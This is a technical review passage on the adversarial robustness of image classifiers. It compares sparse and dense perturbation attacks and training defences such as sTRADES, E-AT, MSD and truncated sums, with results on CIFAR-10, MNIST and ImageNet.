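$$z_i=\operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i|-\lambda,\,0),\;\ell_i,\;u_i\big)$$

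The limits ℓᵢ and uᵢ combine the cap with the valid range. If the clipped changes still exceed the budget, the method shrinks every proposed change by the same amount λ, chosen so that the total is exactly B. The attack then continues from z and can shift its budget to other coordinates, which isn't possible when only the finished perturbation is clipped. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, APGD fooled the network on 92.2% of images when the 16/255 cap was applied throughout, but on only 46.7% when it was applied at the end.

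For each network and attack, Shirian and colleagues looked for the smallest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success. They measured success only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 combinations of six ordinary networks and three attacks, and the median smallest cap was 8/255. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, for example, APGD fooled the network on 89.0% of images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255.

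Ordinary networks are thus nearly as vulnerable to many moderate changes as to a few large ones. Two sparse attacks show a similar trade-off between the number of changes and their size. Modas and colleagues ran SparseFool on an ordinary ImageNet network and found that it needed almost no additional pixels until the cap fell below about 25/255. *AutoAdversary* (2022) tested a targeted attack, which must produce a chosen wrong label, on CIFAR-10. The attack changed an average of 131 colour values at a cap of 16/255 and 320 at 8/255. If every change reached its cap, the total change would be 8.2 at the higher cap and 10.0 at the lower one.

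The 95% criterion depends on how well the uncapped attack works. On an ordinary ImageNet transformer, ViT-B/16, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.8% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without a cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed many adversarial images. The criterion selected 4/255 for this network, but the success rate at that cap is only 85% of the rate at 32/255.

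### L-infinity-trained networks under the cap

Shirian and colleagues also tested four adversarially trained networks with APGD and SLIDE. The table gives the tightest cap that met the 95% criterion.

| Network | Training | APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary networks | Ordinary | 2/255 to 16/255 | 8/255 to 32/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
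| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | No cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | No cap | 4/255 |

The APGD column supports the explanation based on the size of each pixel's change. The two L-infinity-trained networks are the only ones on which every cap removed more than 5% of the attack's success. On both, every cap in fact removed more than 10%. The two PreAct ResNet-18s also fit the pattern, since the attack needed a looser cap on the one whose training included L-infinity attacks.

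The drop on ImageNet may still be small in absolute terms. Of the 731 images that XCiT classified correctly, APGD without a cap fooled it on 152 (20.8%). The 90% criterion implies that each cap prevented at least 16 of these successes, which would reduce the success rate to 18.6% or less. XCiT's advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 was therefore 68 percentage points without a cap and at least 66 with a cap of 4/255. These bounds don't show that the cap increased XCiT's advantage.

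SLIDE gives the opposite result on ImageNet, but it was a weak attack there. It fooled XCiT on only 44 images (6.0%), and still fooled it on all of them when each pixel's change was limited to 4/255, the usual L-infinity training budget for ImageNet. L-infinity training had apparently failed to protect these images even within that budget. SLIDE missed at least 108 images that APGD could fool, so its result is little evidence of whether those images needed large pixel changes.

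An ample budget could also explain why attacks on ordinary networks still work under tight caps. If an attacker has far more budget than necessary, a cap can make the attack much less efficient without preventing it from succeeding. Consistent with this, when the L1 budget was doubled, attacks on the ordinary networks worked under a tighter cap in 10 of the 18 settings and never needed a looser one. But a scarce budget alone doesn't explain the XCiT results. APGD succeeded on only 8.7% of images against the L1-trained network, yet it kept 95% of that success under a cap of 32/255.

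XCiT is the only L-infinity-trained architecture in the experiment. The experiment doesn't include an XCiT with standard training for comparison, so XCiT's sensitivity to the cap could come partly from its architecture.

The linear classifiers from earlier suggest another reading. If B/c is a whole number n and the valid range doesn't interfere, the best capped attack moves the n coordinates with the largest weights by c each. The margin then falls by

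$$B\times\text{the average of the } n \text{ largest absolute weights}$$

With a budget of 1 and a cap of 0.1 on each pixel's change, the damage to classifier A, which has a single weight of 1, drops from 1 to 0.1. The damage to classifier B, which has 100 weights of 0.1, stays at 0.1. A cap therefore helps most when a classifier's sensitivity is concentrated in a few pixels, and L-infinity training tends to concentrate it. The XCiT results could reflect this change in the network's features as well as the lack of large pixel changes in its training data.

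### A larger effect on CIFAR-10

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, provide stronger evidence from other L-infinity-trained networks, although they designed their experiments to test a different attack. They ran the L1 version of APGD both with a conventional L1 budget and no per-pixel cap, and with a larger L1 budget and a per-pixel cap that varied around 12/255.

| Network | L1 budget, no cap | Success | L1 budget, capped | Success |
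|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 12 | 84.0% | 48 | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 12 | 88.9% | 48 | 49.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 60 | 44.5% | about 2,360 | 69.0% |

Shirian and Vadaei warn that the comparison can't establish cause because the budgets differ. On ImageNet, the budget grew almost fortyfold, which could easily explain the higher success rate. On the CIFAR datasets, however, the capped attacker had four times the budget and still did much worse. A larger budget can't explain the worse result, so the remaining explanations are the cap itself and the capped attack's failure to find adversarial images that existed.

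The CIFAR-10 network can also be roughly compared with an undefended one. This WideResNet tops the *RobustBench* table, where the full 8/255 attack fools it on about 21% of the images it classifies correctly. An L1 attack capped at 8/255 per pixel can't fool it on a larger share unless AutoAttack misses many adversarial images. With the same cap and an L1 budget of only 4, the undefended ResNet-18 in the experiment by Shirian and colleagues fails on 86.5% of images.

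With an L1 budget of 12, the L-infinity-trained network's advantage is at least 65 percentage points when the cap is 8/255. Without a cap, it is at most 16 points, because the attack succeeds against it on 84.0% of images. The two networks differ in size and training data, and a smaller L1 budget might leave a larger advantage without a cap. Still, this network resists the small changes in its training ball far better than the larger changes that an L1 attack makes without a cap.

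One controlled comparison by Shirian and Vadaei seems to contradict this. With the budget fixed at 48, their attack fooled Cui's L-infinity-trained WideResNet on 19.6% of images with a cap of 12/255 and on 18.3% without one. But this attack moves every coordinate by the same amount at each step, so it hardly makes large changes even without a cap. Such a comparison can show the effect of a cap only if the uncapped attack is able to take advantage of large changes.

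### Limits based on local image variation

Croce and Hein had already combined few-pixel attacks with limits on each change in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Their aim was to make sparse changes hard to see. For each colour value, they computed the standard deviation across the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and did the same vertically. The square root of the smaller result is σ. On colour images, the attacker can change a value x to

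$$y=(1+\lambda\sigma)\,x,\qquad -\kappa\le\lambda\le\kappa$$

All three colour channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the attacker can brighten or darken the pixel but can't recolour it freely. Pixels in uniform areas can't change at all, because σ is 0 there.

The limit κ was 0.4 for CIFAR-10. If the smaller standard deviation is 0.04, a colour value of 0.5 can change by 0.04, or about 10/255. In a more textured area, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same value can change by about 25/255. The limit is therefore often looser than the usual training budget. On MNIST, the attacker adds or subtracts up to 0.8σ.

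Croce and Hein ran the limited attacks on the same networks as the unlimited ones, but let the limited attacks change more pixels. For each kind of attack, the table gives the lowest accuracy that any attack produced.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels, unlimited | CIFAR-10, 100 pixels, limited | MNIST, 15 pixels, unlimited | MNIST, 50 pixels, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2% | 27.6% | 3.6% | 49.2% |
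| L-infinity | 10.8% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 88.2% |
| L2 | 13.8% | 53.2% | 34.0% | 80.2% |
| L0, unlimited changes | 46.0% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 57.8% |
| L0, limited changes | 5.6% | 62.8% | 9.4% | 93.6% |

They concluded that L-infinity training doesn't help against sparse attacks with no limit on each pixel's change, but gives some robustness when the change is limited. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over ordinary training grows from 9 percentage points under the unlimited attack to 23 under the limited one. This growth is weak evidence by itself, because the unlimited attack leaves the ordinary network with almost no accuracy. When the unlimited attack changes fewer pixels, the advantage can be much larger.

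The comparison between L-infinity and L0 training is more convincing. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity-trained network is 35 points behind the L0-trained one when the size of each pixel's change is unlimited, and 16 points ahead when it is limited. The order also reverses on MNIST. The network trained on limited sparse changes fails almost completely against unlimited ones, even though its training attacks could alter up to 120 pixels and the unlimited attack alters only 10. Learning to resist limited changes to a few pixels evidently doesn't protect a network against much larger changes.

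These limits also restrict which pixels the attacker can change. On MNIST, most background pixels can't change, and turning such pixels white defeats the L-infinity-trained network. Its 88.2% may therefore depend as much on which pixels can change as on how much each can change. The limited attack was also a variant of PGD0, whose unlimited version greatly overestimates the Gowal network's robustness, so a better attack might lower the figures.

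### A direct test

Attacks suitable for a direct test already exist. Croce and Hein describe versions of CornerSearch and PGD0 with the same cap on every colour value, but they used such attacks only to illustrate how visible the changes are. Zhong and Liu added a cap to Sparse-PGD and confined the changes to a fixed shape. At tight caps, their attack still worked fairly well on an ordinary ImageNet network when the shape was a letter of 1,747 pixels, but its success fell sharply when the shape was a circle of 208 pixels. Neither experiment compares ordinary and L-infinity-trained networks under a uniform cap.

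Such a comparison would need the following design:

- Train several networks with the same architecture and data. One gets ordinary training, and the others get L-infinity training with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.
- Attack them over a grid of pixel counts and caps, using only images that all of them classify correctly.
- Run both a gradient attack and a random search. Count any adversarial image found at a tight cap as a success at every looser cap too, so that a poor search can't make a looser cap appear safer.
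- Compare the networks at fixed pixel counts and also at a fixed product of pixel count and cap. Otherwise a tighter cap also reduces the total change.

If the size of each pixel's change matters most, an L-infinity-trained network should keep its advantage until the changes exceed roughly its training budget, then lose it. The change size at which the advantage starts to shrink should therefore rise as the training budget increases from 4/255 to 16/255. If concentrated sensitivity matters more, the advantage should shrink as the attacker replaces many small changes with a few large ones that have the same total, even when every change is below the training budget.

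## Models trained against sparse changes and their robustness to dense noise

If dense and sparse robustness depend on competing features, a network trained against sparse changes should do badly under dense noise. Testing this requires a network that resists sparse changes, and training on PGD0 attacks doesn't produce one. When Sparse-AutoAttack can change up to 20 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, the two networks that Zhong and Liu trained on PGD0 attacks keep 2.4% and 4.5% accuracy. Two others they trained on Sparse-PGD attacks keep 36.2% and 61.7%.

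### Adversarial training with Sparse-PGD

The weaker of these two networks, sAT, comes from standard adversarial training. The stronger, sTRADES, uses the TRADES loss, which adds to the loss on the clean image a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack. Both are PreAct ResNet-18s. For each batch of images, training runs as follows:

1. Pick the projected or the unprojected variant of Sparse-PGD at random.
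2. Run it for 20 steps with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the budget in the test.
3. Redraw the pixel scores only when the selected pixels have stayed the same for 10 steps, instead of the usual three. With only 20 steps, frequent restarts would leave the attack no time to refine its choice.
4. Update the network on the resulting images.

The training budget matters a great deal. The table gives the accuracy of sTRADES networks under Sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels.

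| Pixels changed in training | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

A larger budget probably makes up for the weakness of a 20-step attack. Mixing the two variants matters about as much. Switching between them every five epochs gives 51.5%, compared with 41.5% or 39.4% when using only one.

This robustness comes with a small loss of clean accuracy. sTRADES classifies 89.8% of clean images correctly and sAT 84.5%, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Under 20-pixel attacks, sTRADES is also far more accurate than the best L1-trained network, whose accuracy is 16.9%.

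The 61.7% is too high, however. GRS lowers it to 58.0% on the sample of test images in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. In another experiment, Zhong and Liu attacked an sTRADES network, apparently the same one, by repainting two 3-by-3 squares anywhere in the image, and it kept 46.7% accuracy. Two such squares contain at most 18 pixels, so every successful attack of this kind is also a valid 20-pixel attack, and the network's true accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%.

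The difference is much larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An sAT network there keeps 61.2% accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack may change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the attacker changes two 10-by-10 squares. The unrestricted attack could have changed the same squares but evidently didn't find them, and the attack used in training may have missed them too. Perhaps these networks learned to discount isolated odd pixels, which wouldn't help when a whole square changes.

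### Why one attack step is not enough

Running 20 attack steps for every update makes training slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step instead. Accuracy under 20-pixel attacks fell from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES and from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT. This is called catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones.

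When one-step L-infinity training fails, the usual cause is the size of the changes. The network resists the full step but fails when the same change is smaller, and varying the step size can help. To test whether this also happens with sparse changes, Zhong and colleagues shrank the one-step perturbations by various factors. One of their networks trained with one-step attacks classified 77.5% of clean images correctly, 90.4% of images with full-size perturbations, and at least 69.1% at every tested size. Sparse-AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy to 0.0%, mostly by changing different pixels from those the one-step attack chose. The one-step attack chooses its pixels from a single gradient and can't revise a poor choice, so training doesn't cover the pixels that a stronger attack would change.

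Oddly, the network classifies attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the pattern of changed pixels may reveal the label.

A larger training budget covers more pixels, but it makes one-step training unstable. With 120 pixels, the one-step sAT network classified only 32.5% of clean images correctly. Zhong and colleagues trace the instability to the shape of the loss. Suppose a small update moves the parameters from θ₁ to θ₂, and the worst perturbation of an image changes from δ₁ to δ₂. Under smoothness assumptions about the network, the gradient of the worst-case loss then changes by at most

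$$A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + 4L_\theta$$

where A and the two L terms are constants of the network. The first term vanishes as the update shrinks, but the second doesn't, because even a tiny update can make a completely different perturbation the worst one.

Two sparse perturbations that each change 120 pixels, or 360 colour values, can be up to √720, or 26.8, apart in L2 distance. The largest possible distance is only 6.9 for the L1 budget of 24 common in training, 3.5 for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 1 for an L2 budget of 0.5. These upper limits allow sudden jumps in the gradient but do not prove that any occur, though the large swings in clean accuracy during one-step training suggest that they do.

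Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Fast-LS-l0, keeps the one-step attack and smooths the loss in two ways. It uses soft labels, which spread the target over several classes instead of putting all the weight on one. It also uses a trade-off loss like that of TRADES, which includes the clean image. The loss on the clean image doesn't jump when the worst perturbation changes. They report that this combination prevents the collapse and greatly narrows the gap to multi-step training. The one-step results without soft labels also suggest that the trade-off loss helps, since sTRADES scored 31.0% and sAT scored 0%.

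### L1- and L2-trained networks under dense noise

Tramèr and Boneh give the clearest example of a network that resists concentrated changes but fails under dense ones. They tested each of their MNIST networks under all three norms, using several attacks per norm.

| Training | L-infinity, budget 0.3 | L1, budget 10 | L2, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
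| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

L1 and L2 training each protect well against the other's attacks, but neither helps against L-infinity noise of 0.3. The L-infinity-trained network fails similarly under L1 attacks. Because the ordinary network already has zero accuracy under L-infinity noise of 0.3, the L1-trained network's failure there doesn't show that L1 training increases vulnerability to dense noise.

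A smaller L-infinity budget might reveal differences in robustness among the three networks. Boundary Attack++, a weaker attack that uses only the network's predicted labels, provides slight evidence for this. At the same budget of 0.3, it leaves the ordinary network with 13.0% accuracy, the L1-trained one with 43.5% and the L2-trained one with 78.5%. The L1- and L2-trained networks may need larger dense changes before they fail, or this attack may work less well on them.

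On CIFAR-10, training against sparse L1 changes gives partial robustness to dense L-infinity noise. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the L1-trained network is 53.4% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the L-infinity-trained network. When the attacker can choose either norm for each image, the L1-trained network's accuracy falls only to 53.1%, so it also resists the L1 attack on nearly every image where it resists the L-infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

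The budgets explain part of the difference between the two datasets. Spreading the L1 budget evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes every colour value by about 0.65/255, roughly a sixth of the L-infinity budget. On MNIST, an even spread changes every pixel by 0.013, less than a twentieth of the L-infinity budget of 0.3. The dense attack is therefore much further outside the L1 training ball on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

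This can't be the whole explanation, because the L2 budget on MNIST, spread evenly, changes each pixel by about a quarter of the L-infinity limit of 0.3, and the L2-trained network still fails almost completely. The threshold filters that help L-infinity-trained MNIST networks resist dense noise probably matter too. L1 or L2 attacks can push single pixels past a threshold, so such filters are less useful against them, and Maini and colleagues found none in their L1- and L2-trained networks.

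### L0-trained networks under dense noise

Attacking sAT and sTRADES with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 would test the reverse claim most directly, but Zhong and Liu report no such test in their paper on Sparse-PGD.

The geometry of the perturbation balls doesn't predict how sAT and sTRADES models respond to dense noise. On a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, changing every colour value by 8/255 uses as much of the available range as 64 full pixel changes. Since 64 is less than 120, the dense change lies inside the convex hull of the 120-pixel ball used in training. An affine classifier that resisted every 120-pixel change to this image would also resist the dense noise. But sAT and sTRADES models are far from affine over full pixel changes, for which the gradient tends to predict the wrong direction of effect. They also don't fully resist even 20 changed pixels.

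The L1 results on CIFAR-10 suggest that networks trained against sparse changes may be partly robust to dense noise. But a network could resist sparse changes just by discounting pixels that stand out, which would not help against a small change to every pixel. Running AutoAttack on the two networks would settle the question and take little compute. Zhong and Liu's CIFAR networks use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, which may also affect robustness, so the comparison should include an ordinary network with the same activation.

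### Generative models of digits

The MNIST classifiers of Schott and colleagues involve no adversarial training at all, but they show how a classifier's notion of distance determines which attacks it resists. Each digit class c has its own generator G_c, which turns a short code z into an image. To classify an image x, the model searches for the code that best reproduces it in each class and computes the score

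$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\Big]+\text{constant}$$

where σ sets how strictly the model judges differences and K(z) penalizes unusual codes. The class with the highest score wins, after a rescaling. The search tries 8,000 random codes per class and refines the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

The score depends on the squared L2 distance between two images, so a perturbation with a small L2 norm can change it only slightly. Schott and colleagues use this to derive an L2 distance for each image that is guaranteed to be safe if the search finds the best code. This distance is 0.69 on average.

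The model's accuracy also falls as the largest L2 size that the attack allows rises. It classifies 80% of digits correctly under the L2 attack (L2 size up to 1.5), 78% under the 12-pixel attack (up to 3.5) and 8% under L-infinity noise of 0.3 (up to 8.4). The 8% understates the model's robustness to dense noise. Fooling it on half of the digits takes an L-infinity change of 0.23, which is less than the 0.3 in the test but almost three times the 0.08 that fools an ordinary network as often.

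Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification reverses the pattern, with 77% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 39% under the L2 attack. Dense noise of 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across the cut-off at 0.5, so rounding erases most of it. But rounding also lets an L2 attacker flip pixels with smaller changes. Without rounding, turning a black pixel white is a change of L2 size 1, so an attack limited to 1.5 can flip two such pixels. With rounding, the attacker only has to raise each pixel to 0.5 and can flip nine within the same limit. Pixels that start out grey need even smaller changes.

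The reversal fits the trade-off between norms that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe, but only for two designs. Rounding leaves accuracy at 12 pixels almost unchanged, at 82%.

At least one of the sparse results is also too high. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) ran Sparse-RS on the model without rounding and reduced its accuracy at 12 pixels from 78% to 45%. When they let the changed pixels leave the valid range, accuracy fell to 0%.

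### Truncated sums

Beliaev and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't depend on how far a pixel moves. It extends the truncated classifier of Delgosha and colleagues to neural networks. For weights w and an input x with d coordinates, let s₁ to s_d be the products wᵢxᵢ, sorted from largest to smallest. The truncated sum leaves out k products at each end:

$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}s_i$$

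Suppose k is 1 and there are seven products: 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5. The classifier is right if their sum is positive.

| Change | Ordinary sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| One product falls from 0.6 to −50 | −48.2 | 0.9 |
| Every product falls by 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

In the second row, −50 is now the smallest product, so it drops out. The attacker still lowers the truncated sum, because −0.5 replaces 0.6 in it, but no change to a single product can lower it below 0.9. In the last row, every product moves by the same amount, so their order stays the same and none becomes an outlier. The truncated sum falls by 0.5 for each of the five products it keeps.

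Beliaev and colleagues replace the weighted sums in a network's first layer with truncated sums, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate them. They then train the network on Sparse-RS attacks with a budget of 10 pixels. For convolutional networks such as VGG-19, they adapt the idea without a theory behind it. The table gives their results with and without truncation after 5,000 steps of Sparse-RS.

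| Network | Clean images | 3 pixels | 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary sums | 98.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, truncated sums | 98.7% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-19, ordinary sums | 87.7% | 39.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 VGG-19, truncated sums | 87.3% | 67.8% | 53.1% |

Truncation greatly improves sparse robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the attacker here could move pixels up to 100 times beyond their normal range, where ordinary sums do worst, so the figures aren't comparable with those for sTRADES. The figures would also probably fall under a longer attack. The truncated MNIST network's accuracy against 8-pixel attacks fell from 85.9% after 300 steps to 73.2% after 1,000, and later to 58.8%.

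The theory behind truncation concerns a Gaussian mixture, in which each coordinate is the label times a mean μᵢ plus independent noise with standard deviation σᵢ. The ratio νᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ measures how informative a coordinate is. The random-replacement attack of Delgosha and colleagues makes a coordinate useless by changing it in a share of the examples of at most about 0.8|νᵢ|, so erasing a whole set A of coordinates takes relatively few changes per example. For an attacker who can change log d times the sum of |νᵢ| over A, every classifier has an error rate of at least

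$$\bar\Phi\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\notin A}\nu_i^2}\Big)-\frac{1}{\log d}$$

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The first term is the error rate of the best classifier that uses only the coordinates outside A.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that truncated linear classifiers with the best weights come close to this limit. If the number of changes that a classifier can withstand grows like d^α, truncation achieves nearly the best possible α as d grows. The theorem has little bearing on images of ordinary size, because it requires an error rate between 0.159 + 1/log d + √(2/log d) and one half. With natural logarithms, no such rate exists until d reaches about seven billion, and an MNIST image has only 784 coordinates. The theorem is a reason to try truncation on real networks, but it doesn't guarantee that truncation will work.

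In the problem with one strong and 10,000 weak features, a truncated sum of the weak features withstands any change to one of them, but dense noise that shifts them all by 0.04 against the label cuts its accuracy from about 98% to about 2%, as it does for the ordinary sum. A network with truncated sums might still learn to resist dense noise if trained on it, but the main experiments of Beliaev and colleagues use only sparse attacks in both training and testing.

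## Training one model against both kinds of change

In the problem with one strong and many weak features, no classifier can resist both dense and sparse attacks. The conflict is less severe for photographs. CIFAR-10 networks trained on both L-infinity and L1 attacks usually come within four to six percentage points of the limit set by networks trained on only one kind. Researchers disagree about what causes this gap, and they have rarely tested these networks against few-pixel attacks.

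### The "max" and "avg" schemes

The two schemes that Tramèr and Boneh tried on MNIST run a separate attack in each ball S₁ to Sₙ. They differ in the loss that training minimizes:

$$\text{max: } \max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\qquad \text{avg: } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S_i} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Both cost about n times as much as ordinary adversarial training.

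On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 for L1, the "max" network reached 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could use either kind of change, and the "avg" network reached 59.4%. The network trained only against L-infinity attacks reached 71.0% against them, and the one trained only against L1 attacks reached 66.2%. A single network that matched both scores could reach at most 66.2% against an attacker with either option, and only if it resisted the L-infinity attack on every image where it resisted the L1 attack. The "max" network was 5.1 points below that limit.

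The "max" network averages 64.1% accuracy under the two attacks, only three points above its accuracy under the union. Just 6% of the images therefore resist one attack but not the other, and the rest resist both or neither.

When the attacker can mix the two kinds of change, the "max" network's accuracy falls to 58.0%, a loss of about 31 of the 1,000 test images. Tramèr and Boneh still describe mixing as no stronger than the union. The drop is small, though, compared with the drop for L-infinity noise mixed with rotations and shifts, which cut accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

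### Multi steepest descent

In "max" training, each attack searches its own ball and ignores the others. The merged attack of Maini and colleagues, multi steepest descent (MSD), lets one search move between the balls:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Use it to take one step under each norm.
3. Pull each of the three results back into its own ball.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss, and start the next step from there.

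The final perturbation always lies in one of the balls, so this is not an interpolated attack. Each step needs only one gradient, so training takes about twice as much computation as training against a single norm, compared with three times as much for "max".

Maini and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. MSD reached 47.0% accuracy against the union, "avg" 40.6% and "max" 34.9%. On MNIST, "max" did better than "avg". They concluded that both older schemes tend to produce a poor compromise between the norms, and that the worse of the two varies by dataset.

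In their 2022 paper on quick fine-tuning, Croce and Hein retested the original MSD network with stronger attacks, namely their corrected L1 attack and its counterparts for the other norms. Its union accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4%, and its accuracy under L1 attacks alone fell from 53.0% to 46.5%. Accuracy under L-infinity attacks also fell, from 48.0% to 43.1%, partly because the budget rose slightly from 0.03 to 8/255. The stronger L1 attack therefore can't be the whole reason for the lower union accuracy.

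Croce and Hein then retrained models with all the methods. "Max" reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%, so MSD's 12-point lead disappeared. The models trained only against L1 attacks differ even more. Maini and colleagues' model resisted the L1 gradient attack reasonably well, but its accuracy fell to 7.9% once the evaluation included gradient-free attacks. The model Croce and Hein trained on the corrected attack kept 59.5%.

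Accuracy against the union also fell on MNIST under the full AutoAttack, from 58.4% to 48.7% for the MSD network and from 42.1% to 20.3% for the "max" network.

### Training on L1 and L-infinity only

Croce and Hein leave out the L2 attack because their convex-hull argument covers L2 changes of up to about 0.61 at the usual budgets. The training runs of the older methods support this choice. In "max" training, the L2 attack almost never produced the highest loss, and MSD almost never took the L2 step.

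Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), runs only one attack per batch of images. It chooses the norm at random, with probability

$$P(p)=\frac{e_p}{e_1+e_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}$$

where e₁ and e∞ are the network's recent error rates on training images under the two attacks. If the network fails on 92% of images under L1 and 52% under L-infinity, about 64% of the batches use the L1 attack. As L1 robustness improves, the shares even out.

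The table compares the methods on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained from scratch for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Worst of the three | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% | 195 |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
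| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

E-AT scores 1.6 points lower than "max" but takes about a third of the time. Although E-AT doesn't use L2 attacks in training, its accuracy against them is slightly higher than that of "max" and close to the 68.7% of a model trained only on L2 attacks.

On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and an L1 budget of 10, the hull guarantees an L2 radius of only about 1.7. The test uses a radius of 2, so weaker L2 robustness is to be expected. E-AT's accuracy under L2 attacks was 56.4%, compared with 65.7% for a method that picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

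E-AT can also fine-tune a network that has already been trained. Three epochs raised an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18's accuracy against the union from 7.7% to 42.2%, matching E-AT from scratch. An ordinary network reached only 29.8% after three epochs, and its clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.6%. The best CIFAR-10 result came from a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images. Its accuracy against the union rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its accuracy under L-infinity attacks fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

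For ImageNet, a single epoch was enough. The L1 budget there is 255, which could turn 85 pixels from black to white.

| ImageNet network | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 62.9% | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same after E-AT | 58.0% | 27.3% | 41.1% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| XCiT-S, L-infinity-trained | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
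| The same after E-AT | 68.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 28.4% | 26.7% |

When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the same two networks on L1 attacks alone, the networks reached 27.4% and 33.9% accuracy under L1 attacks. With joint training, accuracy under these attacks was 5.7 points lower for the ResNet-50 and 7.2 points lower for the transformer.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved the union figures only modestly. *RAMP* (2024) aligns the network's outputs across attacks under different norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty that reduces correlations between the network's weights. It compares four methods on a PreAct ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Both union columns use an L1 budget of 12, but their L-infinity and L2 budgets differ.

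| Method | Clean | Union, 2/255 and 0.5 | Clean | Union, 8/255 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 87.2% | 55.4% | 83.5% | 25.5% |
| "Max" | 85.6% | 56.4% | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| *RAMP* | 86.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | 37.1% |
| *RAMP* with *S2O* | 87.1% | 59.9% | 74.9% | 37.5% |

These numbers can't be compared with the 44.0% for "max" at 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The union figure depends mostly on the norm with the most demanding budget, which is L1 in the first setting and L2 in the second. E-AT's low score in the second setting is expected under the hull argument, because an L2 budget of 1.5 is more than twice the radius that L1 and L-infinity training should cover. In the first setting, E-AT matches "max" under L2 attacks even though the hull covers only about 0.31 and the test uses 0.5.

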